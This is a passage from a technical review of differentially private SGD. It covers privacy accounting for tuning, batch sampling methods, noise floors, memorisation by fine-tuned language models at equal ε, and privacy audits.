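The small-batch trials do not save any privacy budget. When σ is above 2, scaling σ and B together hardly changes ε, because ε is already close to the limit set by σ/q. Below 2, ε rises steeply. By the approximate formula, halving both from σ = 2 to 1 multiplies μ by 1.2, the next halving multiplies it by 2.8, and the one after that by about 200. The final settings in the main search had σ = 2.5 with batches of 16,384, so the trials with batches of 128 had σ ≈ 0.02, which gives no meaningful privacy.

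Sander and colleagues left their hyperparameter trials out of their reported ε. They suggest tuning on a similar public dataset and then making only a few private runs. They also say their method is unusable where training non-private models on the sensitive data is not allowed.

### Tuning a narrower model

Wang and colleagues' DP-μP, described earlier, reduces the computation per trial by tuning η on a narrower network with a matching noise-to-signal ratio. In their largest test, the full GPT-2 model had 788 million parameters and the narrow one 76 million. Each run on the narrow model needed about 90% less computation in theory and took 11 minutes instead of 30.

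As a five-layer network grew from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, the best learning rate fell almost sixfold with ordinary scaling but changed by a factor of about 1.6 with DP-μP. At the largest width, test accuracy was 41.8% with DP-μP and 41.2% with a learning rate tuned directly.

Matching the noise ratio can also reduce the privacy loss from the search, because a narrower network needs more noise. In Wang and colleagues' worked example, shrinking the hidden layers from 8,192 units to 128 raises the required σ from about 1.02 to 6.91. With 1,000 steps and a sampling rate of 0.01 for both networks, the approximate formula gives μ ≈ 0.40 for the full network and 0.046 for each narrow run. Adding ten narrow runs to the full run would therefore raise the total μ from 0.40 to only 0.43.

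The saving is much smaller when the narrow network is closer in size to the full one. With a width ratio of four, as in the GPT-2 test, the narrow runs need about twice the noise of the full run. If σ were 1 for the full network in the same example, each narrow run would have μ ≈ 0.17. Ten of them together would have μ ≈ 0.53, more than the final run's 0.41. Wang and colleagues write that the search adds little privacy loss, but they give only a rule for adding up the loss and no measured total. Whether the claim holds depends on the width ratio and the number of trials.

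### Setting the learning rate during one run

*Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (Bu and Liu, 2025) adjusts η during a single run instead of searching for it. It also uses automatic clipping, so C needs no tuning. Every five or ten steps, the program computes the loss at the current parameters and at two nearby points, one step forward and one step back along the noisy update. It clips each example's loss, adds noise to the average loss at each point, and fits a parabola through the three results. The minimum of the parabola gives the new learning rate.

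These measurements need very little of the budget because a loss is one number, while a gradient can have millions of entries. Bu and Liu assign about 1% of the budget to them and raise the gradient noise by at most 1% to compensate. For the earlier run with 1,000 steps, σ = 1 and batches of 500, the approximate formula then allows a loss noise multiplier of about 2.5 if the program updates η every ten steps. The noise in each average loss is only 0.5% of the loss clipping bound.

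The table gives their test accuracy at ε = 1 for a small image model with all parameters fine-tuned. The grid search covered five learning rates and did not count toward the privacy budget. The last column shows results for a simulated private search that leaves 85% of the budget for the final run.

| Dataset | Grid search | Bu and Liu's method | Simulated private search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 96.4% | 93.0% |
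| CIFAR-100 | 79.7% | 78.2% | 74.6% |
| SVHN | 89.9% | 91.2% | 34.6% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 67.0% | 74.7% | 28.2% |
| Food101 | 70.4% | 68.0% | 19.1% |

Their method beat the grid search or nearly matched it, probably because η could change during training. The comparison with private search is less convincing. On SVHN, tripling ε from 1 to 3 raised the grid search's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, so losing 15% of the budget can hardly explain a drop of 55 points. The simulated search must have used poor learning rates on SVHN, and a real one might do better.

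Updating η every ten steps added 2% to 11% to the training time. The user must still choose a batch size and a number of steps. Bu and Liu treat these as defaults that work across datasets, but the earlier experiments contradict this for the batch size. A user can calculate a starting value without looking at the records, but any trials on private data to improve it would need to be included in the privacy accounting.

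### What to disclose about tuning

Papernot and Steinke suggest stating two guarantees when the cost of tuning is too high to absorb: one for the final run alone and one for the whole procedure. For the 15-run search above, these would be ε = 1.6 and ε = 7.7. Readers can only judge the second figure if the report also gives:

- the settings the user tuned, and whether the trials used private, public or synthetic data;
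- the number of runs on private data, including failed and abandoned ones, and the ε of each;
- the method of accounting for the search, and for a random number of runs, the distribution and its mean;
- the data used to compare the candidates, and how the procedure protected them if they were private;
- the source of any settings that were not tuned, since defaults from an earlier project on the same records also depend on those records.

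If nobody kept a record of the trials, the report should give ε for the final run only and say that it excludes tuning.

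## Checking that the batches match the privacy calculation

The calculations so far assume Poisson subsampling, in which every example has an independent chance of entering each batch. Many training programs instead shuffle the data at the start of each epoch and split it into batches of equal size. If the user still reports the ε calculated for Poisson subsampling, that ε is for a different sampling method from the one used in training.

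The mismatch dates from the start of DP-SGD. Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that practical code shuffles the data for efficiency, while their analysis assumed Poisson batches for convenience. Shuffling is faster because picking random examples from a dataset too large for memory is slow, and because Poisson batches vary in size, which makes some compilers rebuild the program. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), many large-scale implementations still use shuffling.

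### How much the sampling method changes ε

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) compared Poisson batches, shuffled batches and batches taken in a fixed order in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* They assumed an attacker who sees the noisy gradient sum of every batch. Removing a record would leave one fixed-size batch short, so they replaced the record with a blank one whose gradient is always zero. For Poisson batches, this gives the same ε as removing the record.

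For one epoch of 10,000 batches with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson batches and above 10.99 with shuffled ones. A fixed order gives about 11.00, so shuffling hardly helps here. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson batches and above 0.26 with shuffled ones, still more than eight times as high. The shuffled values are lower bounds, which Chua and colleagues derived from a worst-case dataset because they had no exact accountant for shuffling.

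A small version of that dataset shows where the extra leakage comes from. Suppose every batch has four records, the target's gradient is +1 and all other gradients are −1. A batch without the target sums to −4. The target's batch sums to −2, or to −3 if a blank replaces the target. Either way, that batch stands out, so the attacker learns which step to examine, and most of the benefit of random sampling is lost. Poisson subsampling avoids this because including one record in a batch doesn't affect which others are included.

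At very large ε, shuffling gives a stronger privacy guarantee than Poisson subsampling, because Poisson subsampling can put the same record into several batches in one epoch, which shuffling cannot do.

The worst-case dataset is artificial, but tests on trained models also found a gap. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of how well an attacker could tell whether a chosen record was in the data used to train a model with shuffled batches. The attacker's error rates give a lower bound on the true ε. With the strongest attacker, this bound was up to four times the reported ε. With a weaker attacker on Fashion-MNIST and a reported ε of 1, the bound was 3.46 for batches of 100 and 0.96 for batches of 1,000. The gap is larger for small batches because their reported ε relies more on amplification by subsampling. The two methods are identical if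 every batch contains the whole dataset.

Some programs divide the data into batches first and then shuffle only the order of the batches. Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of at least 1.00 for this method when the reported ε was 0.1. They found this method, or another that shuffles only part of the data at a time, in 2.6% of public code repositories for non-private training.

### A valid ε for a run that has already used shuffling

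Shuffling never gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed order, so someone who has already trained with shuffled batches can report the fixed-order ε. Each record takes part once per epoch, which makes E epochs equivalent to E Gaussian releases:

μ = √E / σ.

For the earlier run with σ = 1 and ten epochs, μ is 3.16 and ε is about 17.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵, whereas the Poisson calculation gave an ε of 1.6. The true ε of the shuffled run may be well below 17.9, but no proof supports 1.6. The formula for μ does not contain the batch size, so the earlier advice on choosing a batch for a target ε applies only if the program draws Poisson batches.

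### Making Poisson batches practical

In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) overcame both practical obstacles to Poisson subsampling. Their program randomly chooses which batches each example will join, then uses many machines to group the examples by batch, which requires no random access to the data. It then makes all batches the same size by adding zero-weight dummy examples to short batches and dropping examples from any batch above a chosen maximum.

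Dropping examples changes the algorithm slightly. It adds at most

T · (1 + e^ε) · P(a batch exceeds the maximum)

to δ. For the earlier run with 50,000 records, batches of 500 and 1,000 steps, a maximum of 700 adds less than 10⁻¹³.

Chua and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of about 46 million online advertisements, training models to predict clicks. At the same σ, Poisson and shuffled batches gave similar results. When they calculated σ separately for each kind of batch at ε = 5, Poisson batches did better, even though the shuffled runs used the smallest σ that could suffice. Without privacy, Poisson batches did worse, perhaps because Poisson sampling misses about 37% of the examples in a single epoch.

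### Balls-and-bins sampling

*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer method that leaves most of a shuffling program unchanged. It assigns each example to one batch of the epoch at random, independently of the others. Every example appears exactly once, as with shuffling, but the batch sizes vary, as with Poisson subsampling. The other records therefore no longer reveal which batch contains the target.

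The program only has to cut the shuffled list at random places to build these batches. If n examples and k batches remain, it draws the next batch's size from a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 1/k.

Balls-and-bins sampling never gives a weaker privacy guarantee than shuffling. Neither balls-and-bins nor Poisson subsampling is more private in every case, but in the settings Chua and colleagues tested, the privacy of balls-and-bins was similar to or better than that of Poisson subsampling. All three methods produced models of similar quality at σ between 0.1 and 0.4.

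The main drawback is the accounting. Chua and colleagues estimate δ by simulating the privacy loss many times, so their upper bound holds only with a chosen confidence, which is 99.9% in their plots. The bound also becomes loose for δ below about 10⁻⁷, which matters for very large datasets. Later work has improved on this. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) cites an efficient 2026 accountant for a wider family of samplers that includes balls-and-bins.

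For most new runs, Poisson subsampling with padded batches is the simplest choice because the standard accountants cover it. The PyTorch library Opacus supports Poisson subsampling and works well if the data allow fast random access. Ertan and van Dijk used padded Poisson batches with the JAX Privacy library. Balls-and-bins is worth considering when an existing pipeline shuffles and would be hard to replace.

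### A minimum noise level for strong guarantees

Ertan and van Dijk ask how small σ can be before a strong worst-case guarantee becomes impossible. They analyse one epoch of M shuffled batches. Their attacker sees every noisy update and knows the sum of the clipped gradients in each batch, excluding the target's. Subtracting these sums leaves the attacker with M noise values, one of which also contains the target's gradient if the target is in the data. In the worst case, that gradient has length C.

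The attacker doesn't know which batch to examine but can look at the largest value. In units of C, the largest of M noise values is typically no more than about σ√(2 ln M), while the target adds 1 to its batch. The target therefore tends to stand out when σ is below the noise floor

σ = 1 / √(2 ln M).

For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M = 390 and the floor on σ is 0.29. At that σ, an attacker who claims the target is present whenever the largest value exceeds C correctly identifies about 55% of members and mistakes about 10% of non-members for members.

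The theorem turns this attack into a general limit. For M = 390 and σ below the floor, an attacker can keep the false-positive and false-negative rates to a total of about 0.56, compared with 1 for guessing. That alone rules out only an ε below about 1. Ertan and van Dijk get much larger values by applying the shuffling accountant from *Scalable DP-SGD* to runs exactly at the floor. These are their results for CIFAR-10 at δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵:

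| Batch size | Batches per epoch M | σ at the floor | ε after 1 epoch | ε after 25 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 390 | 0.29 | 19.5 | 219.2 |
| 256 | 195 | 0.31 | 18.0 | 197.6 |
| 512 | 97 | 0.33 | 16.4 | 175.6 |
| 1,024 | 48 | 0.36 | 14.7 | 153.0 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 0.40 | 12.9 | 130.3 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 0.45 | 11.1 | 106.9 |

The paper gives similar figures for five other datasets with up to 14 million records, and ε is above 11 in every setting. So a σ above the floor is necessary for a strong guarantee with shuffled batches, but far from sufficient.

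Larger batches lower ε in this table only because σ changes from row to row. With fewer batches per epoch, the largest noise value is smaller, so the floor is higher. The fixed-order formula μ = √E/σ nearly matches the table and does not contain the batch size, so if σ stayed at 0.29, every row would have an ε of about 19.5 after one epoch.

The table does not show the ε of a Poisson run at the same σ. Ertan and van Dijk prove a weaker version of the theorem for Poisson subsampling, where a record has about a 37% chance of being in none of an epoch's batches. For M = 390, this version rules out only an ε below about 0.6. The Poisson ε can be much lower than the shuffled one. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua and colleagues compared the two kinds of batches for 10,000 batches at σ = 0.4, where the floor on σ is 0.23. At ε = 4, δ was below 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for Poisson batches and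 at least 0.226 for shuffled ones.

Ertan and van Dijk also report large losses in accuracy at the floor. With batches of 128 and ten epochs, noise and clipping reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 80.1% to 40.4%. These figures probably overstate the loss, because the authors chose the optimiser settings without noise and kept them when they added it, although noise tends to lower the best learning rate. Batch size also affects the loss. With batches of 1,024 and 25 epochs, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 67.0%, despite the higher σ.

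### An implementation checklist

The examples below use the earlier run with 50,000 records, ten epochs and δ = 10⁻⁵, and the approximate formula for μ where it applies.

1. **Use an accountant for the sampler that actually ran.** Logging the number of real examples in each batch helps to identify it. With an expected batch size of 500, shuffling gives exactly 500 every time, while Poisson and balls-and-bins batches vary with a standard deviation of about 22. Using the wrong accountant could mean reporting an ε of 1.6 when the proven bound is 17.9.
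2. **Account for the logical batch.** This is the full set of examples behind one update, even if the program processes it in smaller pieces to save memory. If a run with batches of 5,000 and σ = 2.51 handles 500 examples at a time, entering 500 in the accountant gives an ε of about 0.46 instead of 1.6.
3. **Add the noise once per logical batch.** Adding it to each of ten pieces makes the total noise about 3.2 times as large as intended, which lowers accuracy for no reason.
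4. **Divide by the expected batch size.** Dividing by the number actually drawn lets the target affect the update in a way the accountant does not cover. It also causes an error when a batch is empty.
5. **Recompute σ whenever B, E or N changes.** Otherwise the run can exceed its target ε. For example, setting aside a fifth of the records for validation after calculating σ increases ε from 1.6 to about 1.8, because the sampling rate rises.
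6. **State which neighbouring datasets the guarantee compares.** If a run satisfies ε = 1.6 for adding or removing a record, the general conversion for replacing one gives ε = 3.2 and multiplies δ by about six. Leaving this out can make two equally private runs look different.
7. **State whether the guarantee protects an example or a person.** Readers may otherwise take an example-level ε as a limit on what the model reveals about someone who contributed many examples, whose protection is much weaker.

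## Testing whether well-tuned models leak less

Two models trained with the same correctly calculated ε can still reveal different amounts about their training data when tested. The most direct experiment on how tuning affects this leakage found that settings that improved accuracy mostly increased it. At equal ε, larger batches, longer runs and, up to a point, higher learning rates made language models more accurate but also more likely to repeat secrets from their training data.

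### Measuring memorisation at equal ε

In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate. For each combination, they calculated the σ needed to meet a target ε between 1 and 16, then tested what the finished model had memorised. They kept the clipping bound fixed, because changing it within the usual range made little difference to accuracy or memorisation.

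They trained GPT-2 models with 117 million and 774 million parameters on 33,508 emails from the energy company Enron. The secrets were 13 strings from those emails, such as a name followed by a phone number. They also trained Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. There, the secrets were the genres in which 52 of the authors write. Both sets include only secrets that a model trained without differential privacy had memorised.

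They measured memorisation in three ways:

- The compression ratio divides the length of a secret by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A ratio of 2 means that a prompt half as long as the secret is enough.
- The verbatim score gives the model the beginning of a secret and counts how often it completes the rest exactly.
- The attribute score asks the model for an author's genre ten times and counts a success if any answer contains the right one. The original Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 13.5% by guessing, and the same model fine-tuned without privacy scored 100%.

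A run with a learning rate near zero would score well on all three, because the model would have learned nothing. Hu and colleagues therefore discarded every model that achieved less than 90% of the best run's improvement over the original model. They measured improvement by the loss on held-out text that contained none of the secrets.

### How much models with the same ε differ

The remaining models were all reasonably accurate, but some leaked far more than others. At ε = 8, some Llama-2 models leaked more than 80% of the genres, while others leaked few. These models were trained on a version of TOFU with three paraphrases of every question and answer.

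Chance accounts for only part of the spread in compression ratios. The table gives the standard deviation of the ratio on the Enron data, first between runs that differ only in random seed, then between runs with different settings.

| Model and source of variation | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2, random seed | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Small GPT-2, settings | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
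| Large GPT-2, random seed | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Large GPT-2, settings | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

For the small model, the choice of settings mattered no more than the random seed at ε = 1, but it mattered about twice as much at ε = 8. The difference between settings also grew with model size, the number of paraphrases and the share of the data that contained a given secret.

This makes it harder to set a standard based on ε. Suppose a regulator tests one model with ε = 8, finds that it doesn't reveal secrets from its training data, and approves ε = 8 for general use. Another team could meet that limit with different settings and still release a model that reveals secrets from its own training data. Even a somewhat lower ε would not rule this out.

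None of these results contradicts the privacy guarantee, which covers one training example. Each Enron secret appears in 24 to 925 emails, and an ε of 8 per email places no useful limit on what a model reveals about a string that occurs in even 24 of them. The experiment therefore measures leakage that users would notice but that the guarantee hardly restricts.

### Effects of batch size, steps and learning rate

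Hu and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts memorisation from the logarithms of batch size, steps and learning rate, to separate their effects. They did this for the small GPT-2 model at ε = 4 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model at ε = 16.

| Setting | Enron, effect on compression ratio | TOFU, effect on attribute score |
|---|---|---|
| log batch size B | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| log steps T | 0.37 | 0.048 |
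| log learning rate η | 0.51 | 0.068 |

All six coefficients are positive and statistically significant. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the learning rate adds about 0.35 to the compression ratio on Enron, doubling the steps adds 0.26 and doubling the batch size adds 0.09. In each case the other two settings stay fixed and σ changes to keep ε the same. Guides to DP-SGD recommend these same changes to improve accuracy.

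A larger batch looks better when computation is fixed, because doubling the batch then halves the number of steps. The net change in the compression ratio is 0.09 − 0.26, or about −0.17.

The earlier comparison of signal and noise suggests why steps matter more than batch size. An example enters a batch about BT/N times during a run, and each time it moves the parameters by at most ηC/B. The batch size cancels, so the example's total pull on the model is at most

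ηTC/N.

If the number of steps T and the learning rate η are fixed, a larger batch size B doesn't change a training example's total effect on the weights and only reduces the noise around it. If BT is fixed instead, a larger batch means fewer steps and so a smaller effect. A higher η directly increases the effect.

Under DP-Adam, which Hu and colleagues used in some experiments, each appearance of an example in a batch moves the model by about η/σ. The total movement is ηBT/(Nσ), or roughly μη√T for a fixed privacy budget μ. The batch size again cancels out, but the exponent on the number of steps is now half the exponent on the learning rate. In the regressions, the coefficient for steps is about 0.7 times the learning rate's on both datasets, between the 1 from the earlier calculation and the 0.5 from this one.

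The product ηT also determines how far the model moves towards the general patterns in the data, so learning and memorising tend to increase together. When η is too high, however, memorisation keeps increasing while learning gets worse. In one series of GPT-2 runs, raising η from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered the test loss from 2.94 to 2.87, but raising it further to 0.003 increased the loss to 3.08. Memorisation rose both times. Lowering an excessive learning rate to its best value therefore improves both accuracy and empirical privacy, while raising a low one improves accuracy but weakens empirical privacy.

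### Choosing between runs

Hu and colleagues turned the regression into three rules for predicting which of two runs with the same ε will memorise less:

1. If BTη is equal, prefer the run with the lower learning rate.
2. If BT and η are both equal, prefer the run with the larger batch.
3. If one run has no setting higher than the other's and at least one lower, prefer that run.

Three of their GPT-2 runs on the Enron emails show how the rules work. The predicted difference comes from the regression coefficients, and σ comes from the approximate formula at ε = 4.

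| Run | B | T | η | BTη | Predicted compression ratio, relative to Z | σ | μ if batches have a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8,192 | 250 | 0.0005 | 1,024 | −0.26 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Y | 8,192 | 125 | 0.001 | 1,024 | −0.17 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Z | 4,096 | 250 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Since BTη is the same for all three, rule 1 selects X, which has the lowest learning rate. X also takes twice as much computation as Y or Z. If that is too much, the choice is between Y and Z, which have the same BT and η, and rule 2 selects Y for its larger batch. η√T from the DP-Adam calculation gives the same order, at 0.008 for X, 0.011 for Y and 0.016 for Z. The predicted differences are only a rough guide, because the regression used models with a small set of added parameters, while X, Y and Z updated every parameter.

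The last column matters because Hu and colleagues calculated σ for Poisson batches but trained with shuffled ones. They consider this unimportant for their comparison because they treated every run the same way. However, the bound for batches in a fixed order, μ = √E/σ, gives an ε of about 9 for X and Y and 13 for Z, instead of 4 for all three. The true values may be lower, but Z has the weakest proven guarantee, so the mismatch could explain part of the advantage of larger batches at equal computation. It can't explain the effect of the learning rate, which does not appear in the bound.

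To choose from a set of models, Hu and colleagues first set a minimum accuracy and then applied the rules in order. If several models remained, they took the least accurate. In almost every setting, the chosen model's memorisation was closer to the lowest available than the most accurate model's was. The chosen model also usually beat the one selected by a simpler method, which took the least accurate model without applying the rules.

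Users can follow the rules without measuring memorisation, but the rules come from a few models and datasets. When the sensitive content is known, such as patient numbers in medical notes, Hu and colleagues recommend setting limits on both ε and measured leakage, and tuning within those limits.

### Auditing the finished models

The differences may arise because the runs did not have the same true ε. The accountant gives an upper bound, and the true ε of the finished model may be lower for some settings than for others. If so, the models with a higher true ε might memorise more.

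Hu and colleagues tested whether well-tuned models leak less with a privacy audit, which estimates a lower bound on ε from a trained model. They added artificial examples, called canaries, to the Enron data and compared the model's loss on these with its loss on similar canaries they had left out. A larger difference gives a higher estimate. They audited seven combinations of settings, with four random seeds each.

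The audited ε estimates varied with the settings but did not match memorisation. At ε = 8, their rank correlation with the compression ratio was −0.13, which is close to zero. For the most strongly memorised secret, rather than the average over all secrets, the correlation was −0.29.

Audited values were much more closely related to accuracy than memorisation was. Their correlation with test loss was −0.71, so better models tended to have higher audited values. In the series with rising learning rates, the audit estimate fell when η went from 0.001 to 0.003 and the model got worse, although memorisation was still rising. Memorisation had almost no correlation with test loss in these runs (−0.05). A model could therefore be accurate and still leak little, but neither test supports the idea that more accurate models leak less.

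The explanation could still be right, because the audit gives only a lower bound on ε, which may be far below the true value. The audit also relies on losses, which don't measure how likely a model is to reproduce a phone number from its training data.

### Privacy profiles that cross

Another explanation is that the runs have different privacy profiles, the full curves of (ε, δ) pairs they satisfy. Calibration makes two profiles match at only one point.

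Hu and colleagues calculated profiles for runs with 180,000 examples and batches of 4,096, all calibrated to ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The profiles crossed only at that point. Longer runs had lower ε at smaller δ, but higher ε at larger δ. The table gives each run's σ and its μ from the approximate formula.

| Steps T | σ for ε = 4 | μ from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
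| 2,000 | 1.43 | 0.81 |

Hu and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but the likely cause is how the privacy loss is distributed. A short run with little noise usually reveals almost nothing about an example, but it occasionally reveals a lot when the example lands in a batch and the noise fails to hide it. An ε calculated at a tiny δ limits these rare events, and to meet that limit, the short run must have a low privacy loss the rest of the time. A longer run with more noise spreads its loss more evenly, so it can reveal more in a typical case and still meet the same limit. The rising values of μ reflect this typical loss.

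### Reconstruction and membership at a fixed ε

This difference affects how well attacks work. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) studies an attacker trying to identify a training example from ten candidates, where random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The attacker knows every other training example and sees every noisy gradient. The attacker subtracts the known examples' gradients and checks which candidate's gradient best matches what remains.

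Hayes and colleagues fixed ε at 4, δ at 10⁻⁵ and the number of steps at 100, then raised the sampling rate q from 0.01 to 0.99, adjusting σ to keep ε the same. The upper limit on the attacker's success rose from about 20% to 35%. An actual attack on models trained on MNIST digits came close to the limit, with success rising from about 15% to 32%. More steps at the same ε generally raised the limit too.

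The limits can be converted into a Gaussian privacy parameter, μ. For an attacker with ten candidates, a 20% success rate corresponds to a single Gaussian release with μ ≈ 0.44. A 35% success rate corresponds to μ ≈ 0.90, close to the 0.925 that ε = 4 implies for a plain Gaussian release. By this measure, the run with tiny batches protected its data against this attacker about twice as well as its ε suggested.

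*Beyond the Calibration Point* (Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues, 2024) introduces a general way to compare such runs. It considers an attacker who starts with some belief about whether a record is in the data, sees the output and makes the best possible guess. The Δ-divergence is the largest drop in this attacker's error rate, over all starting beliefs, when one run replaces another. If it is zero, the replacement protects at least as well against any such attacker.

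They compared a baseline run, with sampling rate q = 0.01, T = 500 steps and σ = 0.54, with runs that had q up to 0.9, T up to 1,500 and σ up to 21, all with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The divergence rose with both q and T and reached about 0.12, so an attacker who was wrong 30% of the time under the baseline settings could be wrong only 18% of the time under the new ones. In runs like those of Hayes and colleagues, the limit on reconstruction rose almost exactly in line with the divergence.

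Kaissis and colleagues also reexamined the CIFAR-10 experiment in which De and colleagues found that σ ≈ 3 gave the best accuracy at ε = 8. The divergence from the run at σ = 2 grew steadily with σ. Raising σ from 2 to 3 therefore improved accuracy but made the model slightly more vulnerable, while raising it further reduced accuracy and increased vulnerability. The differences in vulnerability are probably small, because a run at σ = 2 is already close to the many-step limit. Kaissis and colleagues calculated a divergence below 0.001 between two very long runs with σ = 2 and σ = 3.

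Crossing profiles can explain why more steps and larger batches increase leakage at a fixed ε, but they don't match the memorisation results in every detail. The divergence was more sensitive to the sampling rate than to the number of steps, although the tested range of q was also much wider. In the regressions, however, steps mattered more than batch size. The profiles also can't explain the effect of the learning rate, because η does not change them.

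Reporting μ or the whole profile, as advised earlier, therefore matters most when comparing a run with σ below 1 to one with much larger batches. If the main concern is reconstruction by someone who sees the gradients, the smallest batch that reaches the required accuracy is the safer choice at a given ε.

### When the attacker sees only the final model

The accountant computes ε for an attacker who sees the noisy gradient from every step. Most organisations release only the final model, which can be much harder to attack. In the image experiments of Hayes and colleagues, an attack that used only the final parameters failed at every reasonable privacy setting. An attack that used the gradients did better by orders of magnitude at large ε. Without a list of candidates, however, it needed an ε above 100 on MNIST and above 1,000 on CIFAR-10 to succeed.

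A tighter bound for the final model would have to depend on the learning rate, as the one-parameter example from earlier shows. Suppose a training example is used only in the first of 100 steps, so that runs with and without it differ slightly after that step. With the loss ½θ², every later step multiplies the difference by 1 − η and adds fresh noise. At η = 0.05, the average privacy loss ρ from that training example is about 260,000 times smaller for someone who sees only the final parameter than for someone who sees every step.

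This effect is privacy amplification by iteration, which Feldman, Mironov and colleagues introduced in 2018. Their analysis requires the loss to be smooth and also convex, so that it never curves downwards. A small enough gradient step then can't push two models further apart, and each later step adds noise that helps hide the difference between them. On a flat loss, where the difference stays constant, ρ still falls by a factor of 100 over the 100 steps.

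Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which this argument fails. With the loss −½θ², which curves downwards everywhere, each step multiplies the difference by 1 + η. Each step also magnifies the noise from the early steps, so the later noise hides relatively little. ρ falls by a factor of only about 11 at η = 0.05 and about 6 at η = 0.1. A higher learning rate therefore makes the final model more private where the loss curves upwards and less private where it curves downwards.

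### Bounds that stop growing

Altschuler and Talwar proved in 2022 that the privacy loss of the final model can stop growing altogether. They assumed a smooth, convex loss whose gradients have length at most M, and an algorithm that moves the parameters back into a region of diameter D after every step. According to the summary in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), their bound grows with the number of steps until about

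T ≈ DN/(ηM),

and then stays constant. A higher learning rate brings that point forward. The wait can be long, though. With N = 50,000, D = 10, M = 1 and η = 0.5, it is about a million steps, whereas the earlier example run took 1,000. Before that point the bound grows with every step, as the usual one does.

Later papers relaxed the convexity requirement. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) gave what it described as the first bound of this kind for a non-convex variant of the algorithm. Kong and Ribero (2024) allowed losses that curve downwards by a limited amount, for programs that cycle through the batches in a fixed order. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, also covered some non-smooth losses. Their bound has no closed formula, so a user must solve an optimisation problem to compute it.

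| Analysis | Loss | Bounded region | Bound as steps increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | Convex and smooth | No | Keeps growing |
| Altschuler and Talwar | Convex and smooth, limited gradients | Yes | Grows, then stays constant |
| Kong and Ribero | Weakly convex and smooth | Yes | Stays constant |
| Chien and Li | Smooth, or with less regular gradients | Yes | Stops growing, no closed formula |
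| Liang and colleagues | Smooth | Yes | Stays constant |

Liang and colleagues have a formula that needs only smoothness and the bounded region. Their noise parameter σ_DP is the standard deviation of the noise on the averaged gradient, so in the notation used here it equals σC/B. For a Rényi divergence of order α, the bound is

2αC² / (βNBσ_DP²) + α(1 + ηL)²D² / (2(1 − β)η²σ_DP²),

where L limits how fast the gradient can change and β is any number between 0 and 1. The number of steps is absent. The learning rate appears only in the second term, which becomes smaller as η rises. This term covers the worst case in which two models are a distance D apart before the final noise is added, and a higher η makes that noise larger in the parameters.

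The formula gives no useful guarantee for ordinary runs. In the earlier example with N = 50,000, B = 500, σ = 1 and C = 1, σ_DP is 0.002. With η = 0.5 and L = 1, the bound would improve on the standard μ of 0.41 only if the region were less than 0.0003 across. A single example can move the model by 0.001 in one step, so training within such a region would be impossible. Raising η doesn't solve the problem, because the second term never falls below αL²D²/(2(1 − β)σ_DP²).

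Liang and colleagues also report that larger batches gave stronger protection in membership attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They kept σ_DP at 0.002 and C at 20, so the noise multiplier rose from 0.01 to 0.1 as the batch grew from 100 to 1,000. This is the fixed σ/B comparison described earlier, so it does not show whether larger batches help at equal ε. For strongly convex losses whose minimum lies inside the region, shrinking the region lowers both the privacy bound and the error bound. It is rare for one setting to improve both, but this result does not extend to neural networks.

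Chien and Li cite *It's Our Loss*, whose subtitle indicates that hiding the intermediate models does not in general improve the privacy guarantee when the loss can have any shape. The convergent bounds don't necessarily conflict with this, because they add assumptions and can level off far above the standard ε. The accountant's ε therefore remains the figure to report for a neural network trained with ordinary DP-SGD.

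### An audit that hardly changes with the learning rate

The most recent audit across learning rates seems at first to contradict the memorisation results. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps with batches of 4,096 at a calculated ε of 8. They inserted 5,000 canaries into a single run. For each canary, they added up the part of every noisy gradient that pointed in the canary's direction, then compared the totals for canaries in the data with the totals for those left out.

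| Learning rate η | Estimated lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.65 |
| 4 | 6.68 |
| 8 | 6.70 |
| 16 | 6.67 |

An eightfold increase in the learning rate changed the estimate by less than 1%. Two older audit methods gave lower estimates, around 3.3 and 4.7, which were just as stable.

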